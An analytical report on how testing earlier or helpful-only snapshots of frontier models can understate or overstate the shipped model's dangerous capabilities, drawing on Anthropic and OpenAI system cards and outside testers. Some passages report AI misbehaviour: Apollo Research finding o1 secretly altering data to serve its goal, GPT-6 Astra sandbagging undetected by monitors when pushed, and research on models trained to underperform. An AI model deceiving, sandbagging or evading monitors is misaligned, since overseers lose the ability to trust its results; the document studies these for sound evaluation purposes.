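The helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5 outscored the release snapshot on two biology tests. In one, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. The other was a set of six computational biology tasks, such as analysing genetic sequences with specialised software.

Anthropic made this helpful-only version by training the final snapshot further to remove its refusals. Refusals or partial answers probably lowered the release snapshot's scores. The comparison therefore supports using a helpful-only version, but it includes no snapshot from earlier in training, so it does not show whether one from a month earlier would have scored higher or lower.

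The choice of version didn't change Anthropic's overall conclusion. Even the helpful-only version could not design fragments that both assembled and evaded screening, and it scored clearly below the cut-off on three of the six computational tasks. Sonnet 4.5 reportedly did slightly better than Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on these tests, but some of that lead could come from using a version that refused less, if the older models' scores came from versions with their refusals intact.

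### Two effects that could cancel out

Anthropic ran its human uplift trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an earlier snapshot and did not repeat them on the final model. Instead, it checked that the final model's performance on every automated test "fell within the distribution" of the snapshot's results. It relied on a similar comparison for Opus 4.5's human trials.

The 3.7 check covered every automated test, not just the biology ones, and would have detected a large change in scores. But scores on a noisy test vary widely, so a moderately better model could easily score within the usual range. On the 33 weapons questions, for example, a model would have to improve by many points before its score stood out from ordinary variation.

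The two versions also differed in safety training, because participants used one "with safeguards removed" while the released model had safeguards. Refusals could therefore have offset the released model's gains from later training, making the two versions look alike. Testing a helpful-only version trained from the final snapshot, like the one Anthropic made for Sonnet 4.5, would have made the comparison more informative.

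### Why the cyber results show so few gaps

None of the 2025 system cards publishes cyber test scores for two versions of the same model. Anthropic ran its cyber tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both a helpful-only version and the production model, to check that safety training wasn't affecting the results, but it published only one set of scores. For Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5, it watched for refusals and saw no sign that they reduced performance.

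The scoring method makes gaps between snapshots hard to see. On most of these challenges, Anthropic counted a success if the model solved the problem in any of 30 attempts. A model that solves a problem in 30% of attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 30. If it refused half of the attempts at random, its success rate would fall to 15%, but its chance of solving the problem at least once would still be 99% (1 − 0.85^30).

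The effect of late training would be just as hard to detect. A snapshot that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once in 30 attempts. If further training tripled its success rate to 30%, that chance would rise by only 4 percentage points.

### Different snapshots lead in different areas

Anthropic makes nearly the same observation in its system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Claude 4 models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Some snapshots did better on tests concerning biological and other weapons, and others did better on tests of cyber skills or autonomy (software engineering and AI research). Anthropic doesn't identify which snapshots did better or publish the scores behind the observation.

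If this pattern reflects real differences, an early snapshot could overstate the shipped model's score in one domain, such as biology, and understate it in another, such as cyber, so no single correction would fix both errors.

There are good reasons to expect such differences. Late training raised Olmo 3's mathematics scores while its factual recall declined. Refusals also vary by subject, because developers train models to be more cautious about pathogens than about ordinary code.

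But luck would produce the same pattern. If six equally able snapshots took three unrelated sets of tests, the chance that the same one would come first in all three is 1 in 36 (6 × (1/6)³). Leaving out the early, barely fine-tuned snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was probably weaker, raises the chance only to 1 in 25. So if the snapshots hardly differ, we should expect different ones to lead in different areas. To rule out luck, Anthropic would have to show that the same snapshot kept its lead when tested again.

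Uneven testing could also affect the ranking. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested the best-performing snapshots both with and without extended thinking, which gave those snapshots an extra chance at the highest score.

The comparisons with a known direction don't follow a simple rule by subject. Late practice in coding and tool use might put the final model ahead on autonomy tests, and refusals might put it behind on biology tests. Sonnet 4.5's two biology results fit this pattern, but Sonnet 4's results on the robot task and the first virology test go against it. The cards include too few cases to establish a usual direction for either area, and they give a number for only one gap, which is noisy.

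The system cards give developers a reason to check each area separately. Even if an early snapshot and the final model score about the same on biology questions, a developer can't assume that the snapshot's hacking results apply to the final model.

### What publishing only the highest score hides

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic published the highest biology score across all snapshots on each automated test, to give "a better estimate of the capabilities ceiling". That is a sensible aim for a safety decision, although the highest score tends to overstate capability because it is partly due to luck. Publishing only that score also leaves out the information needed to work out the gap between earlier snapshots and the shipped model.

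Let E be an early snapshot's score and F the final model's. The gap is F − E, but the published score is only

M = max(E, F)

Suppose the published figure, M, is 0.72. The early snapshot might have scored 0.50 and the final model 0.72, a gap of +0.22, in which case relying on the snapshot would have badly understated the shipped model's score. M would also be 0.72 if the scores were reversed, a gap of −0.22, but relying on the snapshot would then have badly overstated the shipped model's score.

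Publishing the final model's score next to the maximum would let readers calculate the largest overstatement but not the size of any understatement, which is the more dangerous error. If the maximum is 0.72 and the final model scored 0.65, some other version overstated the final score by 0.07. But if the final model itself scored 0.72, readers learn only that no other version did better. The others might have scored 0.71 or 0.40.

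Which snapshot was tested matters when a score is close to a cut-off. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic had chosen 0.6 as the score below which it could confidently rule out its next threshold for autonomous research. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. Anthropic says that many of its dangerous-capability results come from "whichever snapshot scored highest", but it doesn't identify the snapshot behind this score. If it wasn't the final model, the shipped version may have scored below 0.6.

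Readers can't tell from the Opus 4.5 system card whether the released model passed or failed a test that Anthropic had set in advance. That result would not have changed the decision by itself. Anthropic also surveyed 18 of its technical staff, most of them recruited from its heaviest users of Claude for coding, and none thought that Opus 4.5 had reached the threshold.

The highest score can also mislead readers about progress. Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 on only the second of two virology tests, by 0.912 to 0.88, although Anthropic's text says it did better on both. Its best result on the first test was 0.845, below Sonnet 4.5's 0.89. The four models from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 all scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on that test, so the scores may have been too close to the test's ceiling to separate the models. Choosing the best of several snapshots would make any remaining differences harder to see.

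Anthropic could publish more without much difficulty. For the Claude 4 models, it compiled every snapshot's scores into an internal report and promised a lightly redacted copy to the American and British government institutes that test AI models. It has a good reason to withhold some weapons-related results, but that reason doesn't apply to two public tests it used in its safety evaluations, LAB-Bench (biology questions) and Cybench (hacking challenges). A table of each snapshot's scores on these tests would show whether earlier snapshots scored higher or lower than the released model, and by how much, without giving away anything dangerous.

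## What do reports from OpenAI, Google, xAI and outside testers show?

OpenAI's reports contain far more paired scores than Anthropic's, but most pairs show the effect of safety training, not of later training. Across 16 comparisons in biology, software and AI research, the version without the final safety training scored higher in six, the version with it in four, and the two were about level in six. There is less evidence about the effect of time. The best example is OpenAI's o1, which scored 41% on a set of software repairs in its release report and 48% in another OpenAI report eight weeks later.

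### How the versions in OpenAI's pairs differ

In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) says that its pre-mitigation models "have different post-training procedures" from the released ones and lack the additional safety training. (Post-training is everything that follows pretraining.) In the system card for o3-mini, a smaller model released two months later, OpenAI (2025) adds that it actively trained the pre-mitigation version to be helpful even when the answer would be unsafe. OpenAI doesn't say in either card when the two versions diverged. The versions therefore differ in safety training and perhaps in other post-training, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether one is also older.

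Safety training alone doesn't easily explain one of OpenAI's results. OpenAI asked its models to find a virus's genome in a public archive and report the first 60 letters. The pre-mitigation version of o1-preview, o1's predecessor, never succeeded, while the post-mitigation version always did. Learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach a model to use an archive, so either something else in the training must have differed or the tools suited the post-mitigation version better.

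Pre-mitigation models may also be more cautious than their name implies. On OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests, the pre-mitigation o1 avoided unsafe answers at least 96% of the time in every category, almost as often as the released model. The pre-mitigation o3-mini did so at least 90% of the time. An answer can be safe without being a refusal, and both pre-mitigation models answered dangerous biology questions that the released versions declined. But they may still refuse occasionally, like Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1. If the pre-mitigation and released versions both refuse a task, their scores on it will match, and neither score will show whether the model can do it.

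### Sixteen comparisons

The table covers o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and deep research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out long research tasks on the web. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), deep research runs on an early version of o3. The table includes the biology and autonomy tests for which OpenAI's written results show whether one version scored higher or the two tied. It leaves out tasks on which both versions scored zero.

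| Model | Test | Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Finding a genome online | 0% | 100% | Post |
| o1 | Finding a genome online | 83% | 83% | Level |
| o3-mini | Finding a genome online | 100% | 100% | Level |
| o3-mini | The same, with a browser | 92% | 92% | Level |
| o3-mini | Ordering DNA, with a browser | 92% | 0% | Pre |
| o3-mini | Long questions on biological threats | No single figure | Refuses | Pre |
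| Deep research | Long questions on biological threats | Above 20% at each stage | 0% | Pre |
| o1 | ProtocolQA (repairing lab protocols) | GPT-4o + 6 points | GPT-4o + 8 points | Post |
| o3-mini | ProtocolQA | 18% | 23% | Post |
| Deep research | ProtocolQA | Lower, no figure | 27–28% | Post |
| o1 | BioLP-Bench (similar to ProtocolQA) | 33–34% | 33–34% | Level |
| o3-mini | Hands-on laboratory know-how | 68% | 63% or less | Pre |
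| Deep research | Virology troubleshooting | 62% | 55% | Pre |
| Deep research | WMDP biology questions | 90% | 90% | Level |
| o1-preview | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 41.3% | 41.3% | Level |
| o1 | MLE-bench (machine learning contests) | 27% | 24% | Pre |

Refusals almost certainly explain the largest gaps in favour of the pre-mitigation versions. OpenAI says so for the long biology questions. For the DNA order it gives no reason, but both versions of o3-mini found the genome equally well with the same browser, so the released version could clearly operate it. The released o1-mini, an older model, had completed the order every time. The likeliest explanation is that OpenAI had since taught its models to decline. (OpenAI says these figures come from ten attempts. Scores of 92% and 83% fit 11 and 10 successes in 12 attempts better, but a gap between 92% and 0% is far too large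 to be luck either way.)

The smaller gaps are harder to interpret. On ProtocolQA, the post-mitigation version scored higher for all three models, but a 5-point difference on 108 questions could easily be due to chance. If the two versions were equally able, one of them would still score higher for all three models a quarter of the time. The 3-point gap on MLE-bench is about two of its 75 contests.

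The 7-point drop in virology may be statistically significant. The test has 350 multiple-choice questions, and both versions could browse the web. If their answers are correlated at about 0.5, which Wang found is typical for two models, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points and the drop is significant. If their answers are uncorrelated, the standard error is 3.7 points and the drop just misses significance. OpenAI doesn't say how many questions the released version declined, so the drop could reflect either refusals or lost skill.

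Safety training doesn't seem to have removed much general knowledge. Both versions of deep research got 90% of 1,520 WMDP biology questions right. For o3-mini, OpenAI published both versions' scores on the knowledge test MMLU in 14 languages. The pre-mitigation version scored higher in eight languages, the released version in five, and they tied in German. On average, the pre-mitigation version led by 0.14 percentage points. The largest gap was 1 point, in Yoruba.

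### Missing scores in cybersecurity and persuasion

OpenAI's written cybersecurity results give scores only for post-mitigation models. Without web access, the released deep research model solved 82% of high-school hacking challenges, 55% of university ones and 47% of professional ones, with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI also tested the pre-mitigation version, but it tuned that version's settings and tools by hand to raise its scores on the tests without web access and on SWE-bench Verified. It didn't do this for the released version, so a gap between the two would have reflected both safety training and the tuning.

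Web access changed the scores by more than the gap between most pairs in the table. The released model solved 91% of the university challenges with web access and 55% without it. Much of the gain came from finding published solutions. When OpenAI excluded the attempts in which the model had found one, single-attempt success rates with and without web access were within the margin of error. Like Cursor's closing of loopholes, a change in web access between two tests could be mistaken for an effect of training.

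OpenAI left the pre-mitigation version of deep research out of its charts for three persuasion tests, reasoning that because the model doesn't refuse these tasks, the production version already shows its maximum ability. But safety training can lower a score without causing refusals. One of these tests is a game in which the model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without arousing suspicion. The pre-mitigation o3-mini won 73% of the time, while the deep research card, published less than a month later, lists 62% for what appears to be the released version. In another game, where the model plays a con artist asking for money, OpenAI reports that mitigations reduced both the number of payments o3-mini received and the amount. The released version of o1 received payments in 27% of conversations, against 24% for the pre-mitigation version, but extracted slightly less money overall.

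OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the results, did not let refusals lower the overall risk ratings of o1 or o3-mini. To be cautious, it gave the post-mitigation versions the same ratings as the pre-mitigation ones. This avoids mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability, but it does not account for ability that a model gains after the tests.

### The two checkpoints of o1

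OpenAI ran o1's dangerous-capability tests and its external red teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour, on a near-final checkpoint. It ran most of its other safety tests on the version it released on December 5, 2024. The two versions share a base model, but the released one follows formats and instructions better. OpenAI called these improvements incremental and judged that the earlier results still applied.

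OpenAI's explanation of the hacking scores gives a reason to doubt this. The near-final o1 solved fewer challenges than o1-preview at all three levels: 46% against 50% at high-school level, 13% against 25% at university level, and 13% against 16% at professional level. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction following. So the near-final o1 scored low partly because of a weakness that OpenAI reduced before release.

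In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that many of the dangerous-capability scores were too low to take seriously, even for a weaker checkpoint. He argued that OpenAI had probably failed to bring out the model's abilities, and that it should have tested both the released o1 and o1 pro, a more powerful version released alongside it. He quoted an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who wrote that the tested checkpoint "does not follow instructions as well" and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

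Mowshowitz also assumed that the refusal and jailbreak results came from the weaker checkpoint, but according to OpenAI they came from the released version. The mistake is understandable, because the PDF edition of the card that OpenAI (2024) published in December has no list of checkpoints, only a warning that the production model's numbers may vary slightly. The web edition now includes a list. OpenAI had not substantively answered his questions two days after he sent them.

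His objection is strongest for tests in which o1 worked as an agent. Poor instruction following can ruin a long task that depends on calling tools correctly, but it matters much less on a multiple-choice question. The near-final o1 scored 59% on the virology questions, 18 points above GPT-4o, and that score doesn't look implausibly low.

### A later score for o1

OpenAI never published a direct comparison of the two o1 checkpoints on a dangerous-capability test, but its o3-mini card contains something close to one. In December, the near-final o1 solved 40.9% of SWE-bench Verified. The o3-mini card, dated January 31, 2025, gives o1 a score of 48%. The o1 and o3-mini cards describe the same method, in which a program called Agentless prompts the model for five candidate repairs per problem. According to the o3-mini card, its comparison scores for models already in use come from their latest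 versions, so the 48% probably belongs to the released o1 or an update of it.

Part of the rise could come from OpenAI having cut the test from 500 problems to 477. But even if o1 had failed all 23 dropped problems, removing them would have raised its score only to 42.9% (40.9 × 500/477), leaving about 5 points unexplained. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on these problems, and averaging several attempts reduces the variation further, so luck is unlikely to explain the rest.

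The released o1 may have scored higher because it followed the required format better, not because it understood the code better. Agentless needs a valid patch, a file of changes that the software can apply, and OpenAI counts a problem as failed if none of the five attempts produces one. OpenAI doesn't explain the rise, and it may have changed other settings between the two tests. Still, this is the best available estimate of how much the near-final checkpoint understated the released o1's performance, and the difference is as large as many of the effects of late training on open models.

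### How o3-mini differed

OpenAI used a near-final checkpoint for much less of its o3-mini testing. In the system card, it lists only the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human judges, and says that all other results come from the final model. But it also reports using a checkpoint slightly different from the launch candidate for an additional run of SWE-bench Verified with its own tools for editing and debugging files.

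The non-final checkpoint scored 61% with those tools, while the launch candidate scored 39% with Agentless. The earlier snapshot's result was more alarming, but the 22-point gap is not evidence that o3-mini got worse before release, because the snapshot was also tested with better tools.

That score seems to have affected the risk rating. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium risk for autonomy, the first of its models to reach that level, and cited its performance on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI is very unlikely to have meant the 39% score, because o1 scored higher and was rated Low. OpenAI would have underestimated o3-mini if it had tested only the final weights and used only the older tools.

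### Several versions under one name

Some of OpenAI's newer models have more than one shipped version. In August 2026, the company put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in its coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the model's system card, labels the versions by month. OpenAI rated both months' versions High for biology and chemistry, High for cybersecurity, and below High for AI self-improvement. Because the ratings are broad, a model could improve a great deal between July and August without its rating changing.

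In the update, OpenAI also tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound, but tests safe behaviour at the lowest effort available to users, because most people use the model that way. Both choices are sensible, but a reader can't multiply the capability score by the share of requests the model accepts to estimate what a user would get, because the two figures come from different effort levels.

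OpenAI has published measurements of GPT-5.5 Instant's behaviour across updates. On a set of difficult requests, the original version avoided forbidden gory content 60% of the time, the May update 80% and the June update 83%. For violent wrongdoing, the figures were 91%, 96% and 97%. These figures measure what the model is willing to write, so they don't show whether it became better or worse at biology or hacking.

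Updates also complicate comparisons between cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. The same practice made the two o1 scores comparable, but only because both cards described the method in detail. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly. Without a note explaining this, readers could have mistaken the change for a difference between two snapshots.

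xAI's practice has varied too. It tested a near-final version of Grok 4 Fast, while its results for Grok 4.20 come from the final version unless the card states otherwise.

### What outside testers examined

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 than the one OpenAI released, although Mowshowitz presumed METR had the final model. With a simple program for running commands, o1 seemed to do worse on METR's agent tasks than a publicly available model. METR then adapted the program, partly by having the model choose among six options at each step. With the adapted program, o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task, and better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had with the simple program.

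Even then, METR judged that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. Such failures can hide a lot of ability. If a model completed 40% of its tasks and 70% of its failures were spurious, fixing all the spurious ones could raise its success rate to 82% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70). The released o1 followed instructions better, so it may have avoided some of these failures, but METR's result doesn't show how many.

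Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested whether o1 would secretly disobey when doing so served its goal. When Apollo told the model to pursue that goal no matter what, it secretly altered data in 19% of runs. Without that emphasis, the rate fell to 6%. Apollo's sample transcripts label the model "o1-redteam", which is not one of the two checkpoints OpenAI lists, and OpenAI says its red teamers used various snapshots between October and early December. Even if the exact snapshot were known, a change in these rates would be hard to interpret, because a later snapshot that altered data less often might be more honest but just as able to deceive.

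In red teaming for nuclear and radiological weapons, ten experts held 123 conversations with the pre-mitigation o3-mini. Eight of the conversations were at first rated High risk, but later reviews downgraded all eight. When OpenAI gave the same prompts to the released version, every response was Low risk, and most were refusals. Users could get less help from the released model, but its underlying knowledge may have been the same.

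Some outside testers have compared two versions of the same model, but mostly on ordinary skills. ARC Prize compared the o3 preview with the released model, and Epoch AI compared two previews of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither measured how much the models could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

### What a score from one version leaves open

When a developer tests only a near-final version, its assurance that later training changes were small doesn't establish that their effect on scores was small. OpenAI called the last changes to o1 incremental, yet o1's score on software repairs later rose by 7 points.

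Refusals can make a low score almost uninformative when a developer publishes results only for the safety-trained version. The released deep research model's 0% on the long biology questions is an example of such a score. OpenAI's result for the pre-mitigation version gives only a rough idea of what the released model could do without its refusals, because OpenAI doesn't say when that version branched off.

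Low scores from a single version may also become less trustworthy as models learn to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitors, it could sandbag on a test without being detected by them. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags on its own, but it makes finding no sign of sandbagging weaker evidence than it was for earlier models.

Testing earlier checkpoints also makes it harder to compare model generations. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 13% on university-level hacking challenges, against 25% for o1-preview. But it tested the deployed version of o1-preview and a checkpoint of o1 that it later improved, so the scores don't show whether the released o1 was worse at hacking than o1-preview, equally good or better.

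## When is testing an earlier snapshot conservative?

Testing an earlier snapshot is conservative only if the snapshot's score, plus any margin the developer adds, is at least as high as the shipped model's underlying capability. This is hardest to achieve in trials with human participants, which take so long that Anthropic has used earlier snapshots in them for at least three models.

### The conditions

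The shipped model's capability can exceed the snapshot's score for four reasons:

shipped model's capability − snapshot's score = gain from later training + loss from refusing or holding back + loss from weaker tools or fewer attempts + bad luck on the test

The test is conservative if the right-hand side adds up to zero or less, or to no more than the margin. Later training sometimes makes a model less capable, which would offset the other terms, but a developer can't count on that.

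Helpful-only training removes most refusals, but the model could still underperform on purpose, or sandbag. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to underperform and another team tried to identify them. Training the models not to refuse did not restore the hidden performance, so testers have to look for sandbagging separately. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran an automated check for sandbagging and refusals on 1,000 test transcripts, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes.

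Whether later training adds relevant ability depends on how much training remains and what kind. A developer that has only tone and formatting left to adjust can expect a smaller gain than one halfway through reinforcement learning on code. However, o1's improvement after its near-final checkpoint suggests that even the first developer should allow for some gain.

Testers also need to give the snapshot tools, thinking time and attempts at least as generous as those the shipped model will have. A table of developers' practices from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, lists 30 attempts per hacking challenge for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI. A model that solves a challenge on 5% of attempts has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. If testers allow 12 attempts and an attacker makes 30, the test will understate what the attacker can do, even if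 the snapshot and the shipped model have identical weights.

Finally, the test must not be at its ceiling. A snapshot that scores near 100% can't wrongly pass a rule-out test, because its score is already above the threshold. But a ceiling can hide differences between versions and leave a developer without a test that can rule out danger. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its autonomy tests by early 2026, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. A developer can't easily add a margin for later training to a survey of opinions.

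If broken tasks put the ceiling below the rule-out line, every model will pass as safe, however capable it is.

### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.5 is the strongest practical example of this kind of inference. Red teaming and uplift trials took too long to run on the final model, so Anthropic used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It then compared the snapshot with the released model on automated tests and concluded that the snapshot had "performed equivalently".

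There are good reasons to accept this. Refusals probably did not lower the trial results, because the participants had a helpful-only version. The automated biology tests produced more than a dozen scores, covering factual knowledge, laboratory protocols, genetic sequences and long tasks with tools. Several had plenty of room to rise, including the best snapshot's 48% on a virology test and 52% on a creative biology test. A large improvement late in training would probably have raised at least one of these scores.

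Averaging many tests can also reveal a smaller change than any one test can. If the difference between two versions has a standard error of 5 points on each of ten tests, and the errors are independent, the average difference has a standard error of 1.6 points (5/√10). A general improvement of a little over 3 points would then be detectable. Anthropic doesn't say whether it averaged its results this way.

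The difficulty is that the equivalence had to be very precise. In the main uplift trial, experts with PhDs wrote a protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus, either with the model or with only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a score more than twice the control group's, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would be an important warning.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Warning line |
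|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 2 days | 4 days | |
| Average score with the model | 49.8% | 66.8% | |
| Control group's average, implied by the uplift | 27% | 34% | |
| Uplift | 1.82 times | 1.97 times | Above 2 times |
| Critical failures | 8.36 | 5.8 | Below 4.5 |

Twice the control group's average would have been about 67.8%, so the group using Opus 4.5 fell only 1 percentage point short. If later training made the released model even slightly more helpful, it would have passed that threshold. No set of automated tests could rule out a change that small.

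The margin was wider for the failure count, since the released model would have had to prevent another 1.3 failures per protocol, more than a fifth of those that remained, to reach that line. Anthropic also calls both lines highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the released model could not guide experts to a working protocol, but weak evidence that it was below the uplift line.

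Automated scores also may not track what matters in a human trial. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 matched or slightly outperformed Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 on its automated biology tests, but was "meaningfully more helpful" than previous models in the trial. A biosecurity expert who questioned the model for two days likewise found that it made fewer critical errors than its predecessors and, unlike them, produced some creative ideas the expert considered credible. Yet its score on the automated test of creative biology had risen by less than 4 points.

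This mismatch is weaker than it looks. The trial compared Opus 4.5 with Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7, which are older than the models in the automated comparison, so we would expect a larger improvement. Its participants also had twice as long as those in the Opus 4 trial. Relative to each group's own control group, the uplift rose by only 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97 times.

Still, nobody has published a conversion from automated scores to uplift. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, scores rose by less than 2 points on one of Anthropic's two long virology tests and by more than 15 on the other, so the two tests would give very different predictions for the trial. A person working with a model for four days also depends on how well it explains things, notices the user's mistakes and keeps track of a long conversation. Late training can improve all of these without changing its score on multiple-choice questions.

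As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refusals could also have hidden a gain if Anthropic compared the helpful-only snapshot with a released model that sometimes declined to answer.

### Training the snapshot further

A developer can estimate the upper limit of a dangerous capability by training a snapshot directly on that skill and measuring the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b shortly before the company published the model's weights. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

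The researchers used reinforcement learning to make one version stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its score on graduate-level science questions. They trained two other versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology and the other in hacking.

In biology, fine-tuning made a large difference where refusals had hidden the model's ability. On long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though some of its training aimed at that skill. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 on only one, by one point.

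The extra training did little to improve hacking ability. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Three other methods, including fine-tuning on successful examples and letting the model choose among several actions, added no more than 4 points each.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's High threshold in either area. METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked most urgent.

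This kind of study gives a much better upper bound than the released model's own scores, but the bound can still be too low if the study uses a snapshot from the middle of training. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, namely poor time management, misuse of tools, overlooked hints and giving up on promising approaches. Ordinary late training improves these skills, so fine-tuning an early snapshot on hacking alone could miss much of what general training would add later. The concern is smaller for gpt-oss, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning.

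The study also used a near-final checkpoint, which the researchers describe as similar in capability to the released model. Even this worst-case estimate depends on the two versions being about equally capable.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

A snapshot that fails every task might be close to its first success or very far from it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, developed a way to tell. They measured a model's progress by its pretraining loss, L, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. They assumed that performance stays at the level of chance until the loss drops below some value E:

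performance = chance level + slope × max(E − L, 0)

Fine-tuning on a task raises E, so weaker models start to succeed at it, and more fine-tuning data raises it further. The researchers fine-tuned snapshots of a small model on different amounts of data, D, and fitted the curve

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

They then extrapolated the curve back to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt, and so estimated the point where a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

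Snell and colleagues accurately predicted when larger models would begin to succeed on four standard tests, using only snapshots with 3 billion parameters that performed at about chance. They could do this for models trained with about 4 times as much computing power as the snapshots on two of the tests, and about 2 times as much on the other two.

The method is better suited to comparing model generations than to comparing a snapshot with its release. An early snapshot and the shipped model usually share the same pretraining, so L would hardly differ between them. Snell and colleagues also warn that their predictions may fail for models trained in other ways, and that fine-tuning on one task may reveal less about agents, which must combine many skills.

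### Extra attempts

A simpler approach is to give the snapshot many attempts at each task. If late training mainly makes occasional successes more reliable, the share of tasks the snapshot solves at least once suggests what share the later model might solve in a single attempt.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on hundreds of training runs in mathematics. In one set of runs, a model's ordinary score before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in its score afterwards. Success over many attempts and loss on reasoning examples the model had not trained on were both much better predictors. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that snapshots with higher success over many attempts generally did better after reinforcement learning. For factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* reports that the gap between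 models before and after reinforcement learning narrowed steadily as the number of attempts approached 256.

These results support using extra attempts to estimate a ceiling, but the model could still exceed that estimate because reinforcement learning may also add new abilities. The approach is also useless on multiple-choice tests, because with four options, a model guessing at random has a 99% chance of picking the right answer at least once in 16 attempts.

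The number of attempts a model needs can help show which attacks are practical. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

### Checking the testers with locked models

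All of these estimates assume that the testers are good at bringing out what a snapshot can do. Researchers can check this with a password-locked model, which performs well only when the prompt contains a secret password. The researchers use the password to measure the model's true ability, and the testers try to bring out the same performance without the password.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. On programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the hidden performance. Rewarding correct answers without demonstrations also often worked,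 but it failed when the locked model almost never answered correctly.

Taylor and colleagues later had similar results with demonstrations. One correct demonstration restored full performance in every model that their colleagues had trained to underperform, while changing the prompt was unreliable. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests a different approach, which uses about 40 pairs of honest and deliberately bad answers to find how the model's internal activity differs between the two. People testing a real snapshot might not have any answers they know to be honest.

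A developer could password-lock a copy of its own snapshot to measure how well its testing team recovers hidden capabilities. For example, if the copy scored 50% with the password and 20% without it, and the team raised the lower score to 44%, the team would have recovered 24 of the 30 hidden points, or 80%. If it had recovered only 10 points, the developer would have little reason to trust low scores the team got from the real snapshot.

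A good result does not guarantee success on the real snapshot. Both groups of researchers caution that artificial locks may be easier to open than whatever hides an ability in a real model. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked small models from the start of training instead of adding the lock afterwards, unlocking took two to four times as much data. More importantly for snapshots, a locked model already has the ability the testers are looking for, so the exercise can't show what later training will add.

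### Setting a margin

If a developer can't show that later training adds nothing, it can add a margin to the snapshot's score. Suppose that a helpful-only snapshot scores 38% on a test with a rule-out line of 50%. The statistical uncertainty is 6 points, and the largest gain the developer has ever seen between a snapshot and a release on this test is 8 points. The cautious estimate for the shipped model is

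38 + 6 + 8 = 52%

This is above the line, so the test does not rule out the capability, even though the snapshot scored 12 points below the line. The test would have ruled it out only if the snapshot had scored less than 36%.

A developer who expects later training to improve the model has to add that improvement in full. Combining the 6 and the 8 as statisticians combine independent errors would give √(6² + 8²) = 10 points and a total of 48%, just under the line. But that formula is for errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, and a gain from later training only raises the result.

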